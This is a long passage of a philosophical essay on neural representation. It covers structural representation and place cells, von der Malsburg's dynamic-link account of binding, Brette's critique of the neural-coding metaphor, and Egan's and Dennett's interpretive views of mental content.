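A different objection starts from James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, two spinning arms rise and gradually close a valve. Equations for the arms and the engine predict everything the device does without mentioning representation, even though one could say that the angle of the arms represents the speed. Anthony Chemero and others hope to explain thinking in the same way. In 2009, Damian Stephen and colleagues used such methods to predict when people working on puzzles about interlocking gears would discover a quicker strategy. Lee and Calder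 think such equations describe neural activity well, and see no conflict with the claim that some of the activity works as a map.

Marco Facchin argued in 2021 that Lee and Calder's conditions count too many things as representations. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms and straightens as it cools, so the order of its states in time matches the order of the temperatures, and this match guides the heating. If some devices of this sort can also work offline and register their errors, they count as structural representations. Lee and Calder suggest that representation may come in degrees, with a rat's map far richer than a thermostat's strip, or that one can accept the few elaborate devices that meet the conditions. Facchin has since dropped the argument, writing in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* that it confused a single structure that resembles its target with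 a series of states that changes in step with its target.

### Thermometers and maps

Maley thinks that the thermometer and the map belong together after all. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* (2026), argues that the two names pick out one kind of representation, which uses magnitudes to represent magnitudes. In a liquid thermometer, the height of the column never falls when the temperature rises. If m(t) is the height at temperature t, then

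if a < b, then m(a) ≤ m(b)

The "or equal" allows for limited resolution. A column that moves only in whole centimetres, from 0 to 100, has 101 heights for an unlimited number of temperatures, so multiple temperatures share a height. Maley therefore requires the mapping to preserve order but not to be one-to-one.

The order must also be natural. Someone could pair 0 °C with 12 centimetres, 1 °C with 44 and 2 °C with 5, and then invent an ordering of heights that puts 12 before 44 and 44 before 5. The mapping would preserve that invented order, but the result would not be a thermometer, because greater temperatures would not go with greater heights.

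A black-and-white photograph extends the same principle to more dimensions. The grey level at each point varies with the light at the corresponding point of the scene, and the points keep their arrangement. V1 is similar, since neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field and their activity varies with what is in those parts. Maley treats place cells in the same way and writes that nearby cells represent nearby locations. Place cells are not arranged in the hippocampus according to the locations they represent, so this is right only if "nearby" means closely connected.

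Facchin distinguishes four things that philosophers have called structural representation: single map-like objects, computations that simulate a process, ranges of states ordered like a thermometer's, and states that change along with something over time. Maley thinks the map, the thermometer and the state that changes over time differ only in what varies with what. For example, one thermometer tracks temperature over time, and a grid of thermometers read at one moment is a weather map.

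This is a persuasive account of what structural representations have in common, but Maley says that it does not settle what makes something a representation. A statue in an office warms and cools with the room but does not represent the room's temperature. The missing condition seems to be use. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory distinguishes the ways a medium can vary from the ways that the operations on it are sensitive to.

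### Has anyone observed one?

Piccinini and Thompson (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, hold that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory, which would make representations as real as neurons. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, disagrees and regards them as something that theories propose. Facchin (2024), in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, tests whether representations have been observed by looking for patterns of neural activity that meet Gładziejewski's conditions, and finds none.

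The firing of a single cell does not have suitable parts. Nobody thinks the first spike in a burst stands for the left end of a bar and the last for the right end. Maps on the cortex look more promising. The touch area contains a distorted outline of the body, with the cells for the hand next to those for the arm. But if someone could move these cells while keeping all their connections, the animal would presumably behave as before, so the layout itself does not guide behavior. Facchin also cites a 2016 experiment in which Konstantin Hartmann and colleagues fitted rats with infrared sensors around the head and connected the sensors to this area. The connections followed the body map in some rats and were scrambled in others. All the rats learned to find the infrared lights, although the scrambled group took longer.

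This argument does not apply to the hippocampus, because one place cell's tendency to set off another does affect what the rat does. But Facchin objects that place cells also respond to odours, to touch and to the timing of events. A cell that corresponds to several things is like a dot on a map that stands for both Paris and Rome, and if most cells are like this, there is no one-to-one match. He reports a similar pattern in motor cortex, where sites that control more than one part of the body become more common as young animals gain skill.

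How serious this problem is depends on what counts as a part of the map. A place cell that fires by the door in one room usually fires somewhere unrelated in another, and the rat does not seem to confuse the rooms, probably because the other active cells differ. This is more like the same printed dot on two different maps than one dot for two cities. On this view, the part that corresponds to a place is a cell's firing together with a particular group of other cells. Maley's weaker condition of preserving order would also tolerate some overlap. But a defender who appeals to groups of cells has to show that the rest of the rat's brain distinguishes them, and the evidence for that is thinner.

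Facchin last objects to treating the space of all the patterns that an area can produce as a representation. Similar objects often produce similar patterns, so the space as a whole resembles a range of objects. But a cell cannot have all its firing rates at once, he points out, so the patterns never exist together as parts of one thing in the head. Replay is a partial answer to this objection, because the cells in a replayed sequence fire one after another within a tenth of a second. Spoken directions likewise represent a route although their words occur one at a time.

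### The binding problem

A rat is in only one place at a time, so the place cells active at any moment mostly represent the same location. Vision is harder because a scene usually contains several objects. Suppose a person's brain has four cells, one each for red, green, squares and circles. All four fire when the person sees a red square and a green circle, and all four fire again when the person sees a green square and a red circle. The list of active cells therefore doesn't specify which colour goes with which shape. This is the binding problem. It gets worse as objects are added, since three colours can pair with three shapes in 6 ways, and four with four in 24.

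The theoretical neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg has worked on the problem since at least 1981. Neuroscientists usually treat the activity of cells as the brain's current state, and the connections between them as its long-term memory. In *Concerning the Neuronal Code*, von der Malsburg (2018) proposes that connections can switch on and off as fast as cells do, and that a brain state consists of both the active cells and the active connections between them. In the first scene, the connections between red and square and between green and circle are on, and the other two are off. In the second scene, it is the other way round.

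The four cells and their two active connections form a very small network that is also a structural representation, because a relation between cells (an active connection) corresponds to a relation in the world (belonging to the same object).

### Where the networks come from

Connections cannot switch on in just any combination. Von der Malsburg thinks that the brain assembles its states from fragments of network that it has learned earlier, and that a few simple forces shape these fragments. When one cell helps to fire another, the connection between them gets stronger. A single connection is too weak to fire a cell, so several signals have to arrive together. If cell A connects to B and C, and both connect to D, a signal from A reaches D by two routes at about the same time. Both routes get stronger because together they help to fire D. Each cell also keeps its average activity roughly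 constant, which limits its total input, so connections that rarely help to fire it fade away. This leaves a sparse network of routes that support each other.

Models built on these principles explain fairly well how nerve fibres from the eye come to form an orderly map in the brain. Von der Malsburg goes further, saying that all of memory consists of such fragments, laid over one another in the same cells, and that perceiving something means activating a set of fragments that fit together. He compares this with a pan of oil heated from below. The oil moves irregularly at first, then some patterns of flow reinforce themselves until the oil settles into a regular honeycomb.

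He suggests two ways connections could switch. In the first, several cells respond to each feature but have different connections. All of them start to fire, but those that also get support from other active groups fire more and silence the rest. Changing which cell is active changes which connections are in use, without altering the connections themselves. In the second, a control cell has synapses next to those of a bundle of incoming fibres, on the same small patch of the receiving cells. The patch responds only if its input passes a threshold, so the fibres have an effect only while the control cell is firing.

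To apply the first mechanism to the coloured shapes, suppose each feature has two cells. One red cell connects to a square cell and the other to a circle cell, and likewise for green. When a red square and a green circle appear, all eight cells receive input. Red with square and green with circle make one set of mutually supporting cells, but red with circle and green with square make another that is just as good. The obvious candidate for deciding between them is position, since the red and the square come from the same spot. In von der Malsburg's design for a visual system, connections link the cells for the colour, depth and motion of the same point on a surface. The active connections therefore record which features go together, but the system relies largely on position to determine this.

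### Matching an image to a model

On this account, recognition is a match between two networks. About a million fibres leave each human eye, but V1 has some 140 million cells, so there is room for many cells with the same preference and different connections. When a face appears, fragments in V1 join into an image network, a mosaic of local features with connections between neighbours. Elsewhere, perhaps in a face-responsive region on the underside of the temporal lobe, there is a model network learned earlier. The two match if each feature in the image has a partner of the same type in the model, and neighbouring features in the image have neighbouring partners in the model.

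Bundles of fibres run from small patches of the image to small patches of the model. Each bundle has a control cell, which fires more strongly the more closely the activity at the two ends agrees. Control cells inhibit each other if their bundles would send different patches of the image to the same patch of the model, and excite each other if their bundles join up smoothly. The brain has to identify the face to choose the right bundles, but it needs those bundles in place to identify the face. Von der Malsburg proposes that both settle at once, and he and his colleagues have simulated a complete face-recognition system that works this way. Matching two arbitrary networks is computationally hard, but it becomes manageable when the cells have types and the networks are flat sheets.

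If structure decides what a state represents, the connections between cells must carry content, because two images can contain the same features in different arrangements. A capital T and a capital L, for example, each consist of one vertical and one horizontal stroke. The same cells could represent the strokes in both letters, and only the connections between them would differ.

If the face moves to the left or comes closer, different bundles switch on and the same model stays active. Von der Malsburg identifies this with Brentano's problem of intentionality, which he understands as how the mind gets from changing appearances to the objects themselves. This is close to Schulte's appeal to perceptual constancies. The network adds a mechanism that could produce them, and the choice of bundles preserves the information about position and size. But constancy still leaves several candidates for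 what the model represents, such as this face, faces of this shape, or a good mask.

### A finite brain and an unbounded world

People can recognise a mug they have never seen before and pick it up. Von der Malsburg infers that the world and the brain must be similarly composed. The world consists of a limited stock of fragments, such as edges, surfaces, handles and typical situations, which recur in new combinations. The brain's networks also consist of fragments, which recur and combine in corresponding ways. A brain with 1,000 fragments could form a million ordered pairs and a billion ordered triples. Most of these would not fit together, but enough would to represent scenes that nobody has encountered before.

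The fragments have to come from experience, but experience already seems to require them. Von der Malsburg thinks that infants escape this circle partly because their surroundings mostly stay still, so anything that moves stands out, and parts that move together probably belong to one object. Infants also move their eyes and hands, which teaches them how an object's appearance changes while the object does not, and touch confirms that it is solid. Some rough patterns for important things are innate. A newly hatched gosling, for example, follows the first thing that roughly fits the pattern of a mother goose and then learns the details.

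He compares perception to computer graphics in reverse. A graphics program builds an image from surfaces, lights and shapes, while a visual system receives an image and has to find the parts that would produce it, even though many different combinations could. In his scheme, the input first excites cells for a great many possibilities, and the cells that no learned network supports then fall silent.

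If he is right, this explains how a finite brain can have unlimited contents, which is a difficulty for theories that give each state its content separately. But it does not explain why a given fragment stands for a handle. A network whose parts combine as handles and cups do may also match other things, so the objection that structure is too easy to match to determine content applies to von der Malsburg as much as to Gładziejewski. Lee and Calder expect to answer it by adding a theory of function, or by appealing to what the animal is trying to do.

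### Do connections switch that fast?

Von der Malsburg admits that most neuroscientists do not accept rapid switching, but the individual parts of his proposal have some support. In 2004, Alon Polsky and colleagues stimulated pairs of points on the thin branches of cells in slices of rat cortex. When both points were on the same branch and the inputs were strong enough, their joint effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. A control cell would need this kind of threshold, but the result does not show that control cells exist.

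Many synapses also become stronger or weaker for up to a second or so after a few spikes. This change is faster than ordinary learning but much slower than a spike. It depends mostly on how active the sending cell has been, so it would tend to strengthen the red cell's connections to both circle and square, which would not help with binding.

Eilon Vaadia and colleagues reported in 1995 that the firing of pairs of cells in monkeys' frontal cortex became more or less correlated within a fraction of a second, depending on what the monkey was doing, even when the cells' firing rates stayed the same. This could mean that connections were switching, but a change in a third cell that drives both would look the same. Von der Malsburg hoped that wiring diagrams would reveal overlapping networks. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex,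 in which cells with similar responses were more likely to be connected. His theory predicts this, but so does almost any theory in which cells that fire together strengthen their connections. Nobody has yet observed particular connections turning on for a red square and off for a red circle.

### Rival answers

The best-known alternative is synchrony, which von der Malsburg helped introduce. In this scheme, cells for features of the same object fire at the same instant, and cells for another object fire in between. The cells for red and square might fire at 0, 25 and 50 milliseconds, and those for green and circle at 12, 37 and 62. Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and colleagues found in 1989 that cells in the cat's visual cortex fired in synchrony when one long bar swept across both their receptive fields. The synchrony was weaker for two short bars moving the same way, and disappeared when the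 bars moved in opposite directions.

Later tests in monkeys went against the idea that synchronous firing marks which features go together. Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner (2003) showed monkeys two sets of stripes that looked either like one moving pattern or like two sliding over each other. Pairs of MT cells were no more synchronous when the stripes looked like one pattern. Even if synchrony did mark which features go together, something else would have to determine that, as with the active connections in the eight-cell example.

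Another answer is that the brain has cells for combinations of features. If one cell fires for red squares and another for red circles, the two scenes produce different activity and no further binding is needed. The usual objection is that this takes too many cells. Ten colours, ten shapes, ten positions and ten directions of motion need 40 cells if each cell handles one feature, and 10,000 if each handles one combination of four. The cells with mixed selectivity that Rigotti and colleagues recorded reduce this problem, because together they can distinguish far more scenes than there are cells. Such cells undoubtedly exist, while the existence of rapidly switching connections is less certain. They also blur the contrast with von der Malsburg's account, in which the winning red cell fires for red with a square but not for red with a circle, and so is a combination cell in practice. The difference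 is that his cell gets its preference from the network around it and can take part in new, larger networks.

Anne Treisman proposed in 1980 that early visual areas register colours and shapes separately, and that a person combines them by attending to one location at a time, so that only the features there are active together. This predicts that people will combine features wrongly when their attention is limited, and Treisman and Hilary Schmidt found such mistakes in 1982. People who glimpsed several coloured letters while also reporting digits often saw a letter in another letter's colour. A man with damage to both parietal lobes, known as R.M., made such mistakes even when he could look at two letters for as long as ten seconds. He was also very poor at locating things, which suggests that people rely on location to decide which features belong together.

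## The case against the idea of a neural code

Von der Malsburg objects to describing a brain state as a list of active cells, because the list leaves out the connections between them. Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist, doubts that neurons use a code at all. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (Brette, 2018), he describes the neural code as a metaphor from communication, in which spikes carry messages about properties of the world to the brain. He argues that spike counts leave out the experimental conditions needed to interpret them, and that a code informs only someone who already knows what its symbols stand for. He also argues that spikes are events in a loop between brain, body and world, rather than readings passed along a chain. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the article, and Brette replied to them in *Neural coding* (2019).

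Part of the disagreement concerns the word "encode". A physiologist who says that a cell encodes the tilt of a line may mean only that its firing varied with the tilt in an experiment. Brette accepts this use. He objects when the physiologist adds that the brain reads or decodes the cell's firing, because this is a claim about how the brain works, and the experiment did not test it. Two commentators, Schultz and Gava, propose a modest definition, in which a neural code is the set of rules that relate sensory events to neural activity. Brette replies with their own example of the cells that drive the heartbeat, which fire faster when an animal runs. Schultz and Gava deny that these cells encode running speed, so they must mean more by a code than a reliable relation.

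### Tuning curves outside the experiment

An experimenter measures a tuning curve by varying one feature and holding the others fixed. Inferring the feature from a spike count requires knowing those fixed conditions, which the count does not contain. This is why a single V1 cell's spike count could not determine a line's tilt when the contrast also varied.

Cones, the light receptors for colour vision, are a simpler case. A cone's response depends on how many photons it absorbs, and it absorbs some wavelengths better than others. Suppose a cone absorbs 10 per cent of the photons at one wavelength and 5 per cent at a longer one. If every flash in an experiment contains 1,000 photons, the cone absorbs either 100 or 50, and its response identifies the wavelength perfectly. But a flash of 2,000 photons at the longer wavelength also gives 100 absorbed photons, so outside the experiment the same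 response could come from either wavelength. In 1979 Francis Crick called the mistake of assuming that one cell's response can identify a stimulus in this way the "fallacy of the overwise neuron".

In another commentary, Sidney Lehky and Anne Sereno accept that defining codes by tuning curves is a problem, and propose replacing the single cell with a large population. This helps with the cones. A second kind of cone that absorbs 4 per cent at the first wavelength and 8 per cent at the second would absorb 40 photons from the 1,000-photon flash and 160 from the 2,000-photon flash, so the two cones together can distinguish flashes that the first cone alone cannot.

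However, adding cells helps only if they respond differently to the stimuli being distinguished. Yellow light of a single wavelength and a suitable mixture of red and green light have the same effect on all three kinds of human cone, which is why a screen with no yellow lights can display yellow. If an experimenter fitted a decoder to the cones' responses to single wavelengths and then applied it to their responses to the screen, its output would be a wavelength that the screen does not emit. The experimenter could include mixtures when fitting the decoder, but its success would still depend on which conditions the experimenter had thought of.

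Many sensory cells also adapt to a constant stimulus, as Adrian's frog receptors did. Researchers sometimes explain this as a way of transmitting more information, since it keeps the cells sensitive to changes. Brette points out that the information increases only for someone who knows how the relation between stimulus and firing has changed. The experimenter knows this, but the rest of the brain has no separate access to the stimulus. Brette therefore asks for evidence that later stages compensate for the change. The same evidence is needed for representational drift, and Micou and O'Leary's self-correcting decoder shows one way a brain might compensate.

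These points do not undermine tuning curves, because a physiologist can answer them by varying more features and recording more cells. They are more damaging to the idea that a V1 cell's spikes stand for tilt in an animal's ordinary life, when contrast, distance and movement all vary at once.

### Who knows what the symbols mean

In his commentary, Bjorn Merker defines a code as a rule that pairs items in one domain with items in another, where a different pairing would have worked as well. In the genetic code, for example, each group of three nucleotides corresponds to an amino acid. Morse code is similar, and someone who hears it without knowing the table learns very little. In an experiment on a monkey, the physiologist knows the table from having chosen the stimuli.

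Robert Mirski and Mark Bickhard, who side with Brette in their commentary, infer that a code always needs an interpreter who already knows both its signals and what they stand for. If that interpreter were inside the brain, we would have to ask how it knows this, and the same problem would arise again, as with derived content. Brette concludes that codes cannot explain how a brain comes to know about anything.

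Lee de-Wit and colleagues accept that neuroscientists pay too much attention to what an experimenter can decode, and suggest asking what the brain could decode instead. Brette thinks this still relies on the metaphor of decoding. A decoder converts a signal back into the original message, so a decoder for tilt takes in spikes and puts out an angle. Nothing in the brain puts out an angle, because the cells that receive the spikes produce more spikes, and eventually a muscle moves.

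The regress argument is effective against a theory on which spikes have content because something reads them. It does not obviously apply to theories that base content on information or biological function, because they do not need a reader. Millikan's beavers dive at a splash without looking up what it means, and on her theory the splash still means danger. A cell could respond usefully to spikes in the same way, without knowing anything. So the regress shows that correspondence alone does not produce content, which most philosophers who defend neural representation already accept.

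Brette also argues that codes have no structure. Suppose one cell's firing rate stands for the position of a cup and another's for the position of a saucer. The two rates contain enough information to work out whether the cup is on the saucer, but nothing in them expresses this until something compares them. Sentences do have structure, since "the cup is on the saucer" and "the saucer is on the cup" contain the same words in different relations.

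Lehky and Sereno answer with intrinsic coding, which uses the relations among population responses. A person's response to a horse might be closer to the response to a donkey than to the response to a teapot, whatever the individual cells are tuned to. Brette replies that a vector of firing rates has no more structure than a single rate. It is the experimenter who compares the responses and notices that two are similar, and the responses have this similarity without representing it. Facchin similarly objects that the patterns an area can produce never exist in the head at the same time.

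Brette's reply seems right about similarities that only an experimenter measures, but some similarities have effects. If a mouse gets a shock with one odour and afterwards also retreats from a second odour that activates many of the same cells, the overlap between the two neural responses would explain part of what the mouse does, because the shock altered the connections of the shared cells. The same holds for the links among place cells, which affect the order in which the cells fire. The argument about relations therefore counts against treating a brain state as a list of independent numbers, but not against von der Malsburg or the defenders of structural representation, who also object to such lists.

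### Spikes in a loop

Downstream cells receive spikes one at a time, never a firing rate, and each spike briefly changes their voltage. Brette therefore regards a spike as an action that occurs at a definite time, and a firing rate as a physiologist's measurement of many such actions.

Brette's example is the stretch reflex. When a muscle lengthens, a sensory cell fires and excites a motor cell, which makes the muscle contract. The contraction shortens the muscle, which changes what the sensory cell does next. Brette thinks it is unnecessary to say that the sensory cell encodes the muscle's length, as Adrian's frog experiments might suggest, or to look for the place where the motor cell subtracts that length from a desired one. A model of the circuit and the muscle together can show that the muscle settles at a stable length, and it does not need a step in which anything reads or subtracts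 that length.

Brette compares the coding picture to a bureaucracy. One official looks at an image, fills in a form for the tilt of a line, and sends it to a colleague, who uses it to fill in another form. A form can be kept for as long as necessary and is not changed by being read, whereas spikes vanish as soon as they occur and the cells that receive them often send signals back. Brette also asks what the official in charge of tilt should write when there is no line. The tuning of V1 cells also changes with the animal's task. Charles Gilbert and Wu Li explain this by saying that higher areas instruct the cells to perform a certain calculation and interpret the results accordingly. Brette asks what a cell does when several higher areas send it different instructions, and what coordinates those areas.

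Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, defend the causal claims that physiologists make about the brain. Brette had argued that only the whole animal has functions, since only the animal has goals. Barack and Jaegle reply that biologists routinely assign functions to parts. The heart circulates blood and the kidneys clean it, although the goals these serve belong to the animal. They also argue that a system can be circular while each pair of elements in it stands in a one-way relation of encoding and decoding. Finally, they point out that engineers approximate continuous systems very well in small separate steps, and that artificial networks that work in such steps can produce handwriting and speech and control robots. They say the steps belong to the analysis and the brain does not need to have the same ones.

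Brette answers with the example of a car park that has ten spaces for twelve employees. The last two to arrive each morning have to park in the street. The boss notices that early arrivals always find a space, and a test would confirm it, because any employee who starts coming earlier gets one. He concludes that everybody should get up earlier. But if all twelve arrive an hour earlier, two still have to park in the street. The test result holds for each employee while the others keep to their usual times, but it doesn't show how the car park works.

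Experiments on brains can mislead in the same way. Chloé Huetz and colleagues support neural codes by noting that electrical stimulation of the auditory nerve makes people hear sounds, and that stimulation of visual cortex biases what they see. Brette replies that these experiments show that neural activity has effects, which nobody doubts, but not that the effects occur because other cells decode the activity.

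His other example is a set of three gears, each of which touches the other two. Any two could turn on their own, but the three together are stuck. If the first turns clockwise, the second has to turn anticlockwise, and the third would have to turn both ways at once. Brette takes this to show that one cannot understand a system from its pairs. Yet the proof that the gears are stuck uses only a rule about pairs, that touching gears turn in opposite directions, and applies it to every contact. Barack and Jaegle could accept the example and say that analyzing a system into parts works as long as the analysis includes all the connections.

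A careful modeller can avoid the problems of method these examples illustrate, but the examples do more harm to coding as a theory. Barack and Jaegle defend the theory by placing the chain from stimulus to code to decoder in the analysis rather than in the brain. This gives up the claim that the chain describes how the brain produces behaviour, which is the claim Brette set out to attack.

### Where Brette accepts codes

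In his reply, Brette allows that some parts of the nervous system face a communication problem. Light has to become an electrical signal before an animal can use it, and it is reasonable to ask how much noise this conversion adds. The optic nerve is a second case, because about a million fibres have to carry signals from more than a hundred million light receptors. In 1961 Horace Barlow proposed that the retina removes redundancy from these signals, and Brette accepts that information theory is the right tool for testing this.

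Even here, he argues that the statistics of natural light cannot fully explain how an animal sees colour, because species that live in the same surroundings can have quite different colour vision. He also doubts that the approach extends from light to properties such as being a tree. If minds construct the category "tree", the world does not contain it as a message to be transmitted.

Brette also distinguishes between behaving as if one had calculated something and encoding each term of the calculation. Randy Gallistel's commentary describes animals that navigate by the sun. To fly due east (90 degrees from north) when the sun stands at 150 degrees, an animal has to keep the sun 60 degrees to its right. Gallistel says that the animal's brain must subtract one angle from the other and must therefore encode both. Brette replies that the flight shows only that the animal behaves as if it subtracted.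 Finding out whether any cells stand for the two angles requires studying the brain, not just the flight.

Brette argues that the idea of a code misled researchers who study hearing. Mammals locate high-pitched sounds mainly by the difference in loudness between the two ears. Physiologists had found cells in the lateral superior olive, a part of the brainstem, whose firing rate rises or falls steadily with this difference, and for decades they thought these cells encoded it. In 2018 Tom Franken and colleagues reported that the recordings had mostly come from local cells. The principal cells, which project to other areas, respond only briefly to sounds from one side. Brette blames the appeal of the coding explanation for the delay in finding this mistake. But Franken's group found it by ordinary recording, and a brief response can also carry information about where a sound is, so the case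 is a stronger argument against neglecting evidence than against the idea of a neural code.

Several commentators took Brette to reject representation altogether, and others regretted that he does not. He thinks both groups equate representations with codes. But he believes that animals act on abstract properties of their situation, including properties of things that are no longer present. For example, a cat can turn its eyes toward the source of a click that lasts a tenth of a millisecond. It cannot do this by turning until the sound is equally loud in both ears, because the sound ends before the cat starts to move. Brette therefore needs some account of what the cat has in its head between the click and the movement.

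### Anticipation

The account he prefers starts from the animal's actions. If a sound continues on the right and the cat turns its head that way, the sound gets quieter in the right ear and louder in the left until the two are equal. A cat that has learned how its sensations change with its movements could treat the location of a sound as a set of expectations about what would happen if it moved. The cat can find out by moving what a pattern of firing stands for, so nobody has to tell it.

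Bickhard has developed this idea into a theory called interactivism, which holds that representations are anticipations of possible interactions and of how they would affect the animal's later states. Such anticipations do not have to describe anything. When a person on a bus braces for a left turn, their readiness consists of how their muscles are set and which reflexes are primed. It can also be wrong, as when the bus turns right. *The brain, in theory*, the website's summary of Brette's 2026 book, treats posture as an example of anticipation for similar reasons. The book extends his criticism of codes to computation, information and prediction.

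Brette distinguishes anticipation from predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and corrects itself when the prediction fails. He considers such prediction a very narrow kind of anticipation. An animal also needs to know what would happen if it jumped and if it stayed, and at most one of these outcomes will become its next input.

What an animal can anticipate depends on its body. Brette mentions a children's book in which a frog, a dog and a mouse come across a potty, which the frog sees as a bathtub, the dog as a bowl and the mouse as a slide. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a given animal can sense it and act in it. Alex Gomez-Marin thinks, and Brette agrees, that a tuning curve belongs to the experimenter's *Umwelt* and not to the monkey's.

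Paul Cisek, whose commentary defends a sensorimotor alternative to coding, starts from what spikes do rather than what they correlate with. He argues that spikes direct the continuing exchange between an animal and its surroundings, so they correspond partly to the world and partly to the animal's needs and its ways of meeting them. Cisek calls this activity a pragmatic representation, which "doesn't describe the world but instead mediates interaction with it". This idea would fit the MT cells whose activity changed with the surrounding motion but did not exactly match either the motion on the retina or the motion of the object, although it does not predict how much their activity should change.

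Anticipation allows an animal to discover its own errors. A walker who mistakes a twig for a snake expects it to move when prodded. When it lies still, the expectation fails, and the walker can learn from this. The walker's state is also false on a theory based on evolutionary history, but that theory does not explain how the walker could discover the error.

One difficulty is that a walker who runs away never tests the expectation, so the state can be false only because the twig would have stayed still. The content then depends on many facts about what would have happened, and a defender of the account has to say which of them count. If a frog that snaps at a lead pellet anticipates only the touch of a small object on its tongue, the pellet satisfies that anticipation. If it anticipates food, one has to explain what makes the anticipation concern food, the same question that arose about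 the frog for Neander and Millikan. People also think about things they can never interact with, such as Elvis, and it is unclear which anticipations would make a thought be about him.

Brette concedes that his alternative arguably raises more questions than it solves, and claims only that the coding metaphor hides these questions. That is a reasonable argument for asking them, but the anticipation account is still a research programme, while coding analyses already produce measurements that other laboratories can check.

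### Structures and values

Two proposals in a special issue of *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* keep the word "representation" but drop the idea that single cells encode things. Sprevak and Fallon summarise both in *Intro to the Symposium*. Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan hold that a claim about neural representation is a claim that some latent structure governs how the whole organism responds. The structure could take many physical forms, and in some of them what a single cell responds to would hardly matter.

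Ryan's earlier research on memory shows what such a structure might be. In 2015 he and his colleagues trained mice to fear a box, then gave them a drug that blocks the making of new proteins, which memories normally need to last. The next day the mice did not freeze in the box. But the experimenters had labelled the cells active during training, and when they switched these cells on with light, the mice froze. The memory had apparently survived in the pattern of connections among the cells, but the box no longer triggered it, so a search for cells that fired in response to the box would have missed it.

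The proposal's breadth is also its weakness. Mace observes in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that researchers who believe in engrams, the lasting traces of memories, have not settled whether an engram is a structure, a mechanism or an activity. If a latent structure can be any of these, evidence that one exists does little to show which part of the brain has the content. Burnston and Ryan could reply that we can identify the structure by its effect on behaviour, but then they need experiments like Ryan's in each case.

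The neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell proposes that neuroscientists identify which relations between an organism and its environment are good or bad for its continued existence, instead of matching spikes with contents. Whether a relation has this kind of meaning is then a question about adaptive behaviour, learning and evolution, which biologists know how to investigate.

The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* explains Mitchell's work with Henry Potter using the example of a tone that first signals a reward and later a punishment. The auditory cortex sends the same signals before and after the change, but the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, responds to them differently, and the animal now avoids what it used to approach. The example makes their approach plausible, but a defender of codes can also describe it, by saying that the auditory cortex encodes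 the tone and the orbitofrontal cortex encodes its value. Both descriptions fit the same cell activity, but they differ on whether the auditory signals mean anything to the animal before the orbitofrontal cortex has responded.

However, good and bad are too coarse to distinguish most contents. A leopard and an eagle are both bad for a vervet monkey, but it climbs a tree in response to a leopard and looks up in response to an eagle. Mitchell can distinguish the two predators by what the monkey has to do to survive, but this brings his view close to Millikan's, so the dispute about the frog applies to it too.

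## The view that scientists supply the content

Theories based on information, function and structure disagree about what a frog's cells represent when it snaps at a lead pellet, but their defenders mostly assume that one answer is correct. The philosopher Frances Egan rejects this assumption. On her "deflationary account" of mental representation, the cells and their effects on the frog are real, but the scientist supplies the content. A neuroscientist who says that the cells represent flies has picked a description that suits the question at hand, and a colleague with another question could equally well say that they represent small dark moving things.

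### A device that adds

Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* begins by describing an adding device with two mappings. A realization function groups the device's physical states into the types that matter to how it works. An interpretation function pairs those types with numbers. The device adds if the states paired with n and m always cause the state paired with n + m.

Suppose an output group of cells fires as many spikes as two input groups combined. Two spikes could come from any two cells in the first input group, and the realization function counts all these patterns as one state. The interpretation function pairs that state with 2, three spikes in the second input group with 3, and five spikes in the output group with 5. The first two states cause the third, and 2 + 3 = 5, so the circuit adds. But someone could instead pair n spikes with 2ⁿ. The same three states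 would then stand for 4, 8 and 32, and since 4 × 8 = 32, the circuit would multiply.

In slides for a talk, Egan (2018) recommended being "straightforwardly realist" about such mathematical contents. More recently, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan sees little point in asking whether a brain structure really represents a particular vector. The later view fits the example better, since nothing in the spikes favours adding over multiplying.

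Neither pairing refers to anything outside the circuit. If one input group fired once for each step an animal took in the morning, and the other once for each step it took in the afternoon, a theorist could say that the output represents the day's total. In another animal, the same circuit might count berries. Egan calls steps and berries cognitive content, and she excludes them from what she calls the theory proper.

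One of Egan's examples is David Marr's theory of early vision, in which the visual system blurs the image slightly to remove noise and then computes how brightness changes across it. For a row of six points with brightness 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50, adding the brightness of each inner point's two neighbours and subtracting twice its own gives 0, 40, −40 and 0. The sign changes where the brightness jumps. Theorists say that the cells involved represent an edge. Egan thinks the calculation already explains how the animal finds edges when combined with the fact that, in its normal surroundings, such jumps usually come from the edges of things. She calls facts like this the ecological component of the theory.

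On this view, talk of edges is a gloss, an informal description that accompanies the theory. It connects the calculation with the ability the theorist wants to explain, such as seeing where things are. It also helps people follow what happens inside the system, and early in a project it can stand in for details that nobody has worked out. The best gloss depends on its purpose. "Fly" suits an explanation of the frog's place in its environment, "food" an explanation of how the frog survives, and "small dark moving thing" an explanation of how its visual system works.

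In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Egan claims that calling a brain state a representation does not presuppose any special relation between it and what it is about, that the same kind of state could have had another content or none, and that people always attribute content for some purpose. She answers the complaint that this makes representation disappear by pointing out that biochemistry did away with the vital force that people once thought living things contained. She argues that if science explains how brains represent, the explanation has to stop using the word "represent" at some point.

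### Dennett's stance and Richmond's question

Daniel Dennett had already tied content to interpretation, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). To take the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. One can predict that a chess program will protect its queen without knowing anything about its circuits. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour one can reliably predict this way has beliefs, and there is no deeper fact about whether it really has them.

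Dennett imagined a vending machine that accepts American quarters. Its owners move it to Panama, where a local coin of the same size and weight triggers the same internal state. The state seems to be an error when the first Panamanian coin triggers it, but it seems correct once the owners are using the machine to collect those coins. The machine's internal workings stay the same, and Dennett saw no exact moment at which the state's meaning changed.

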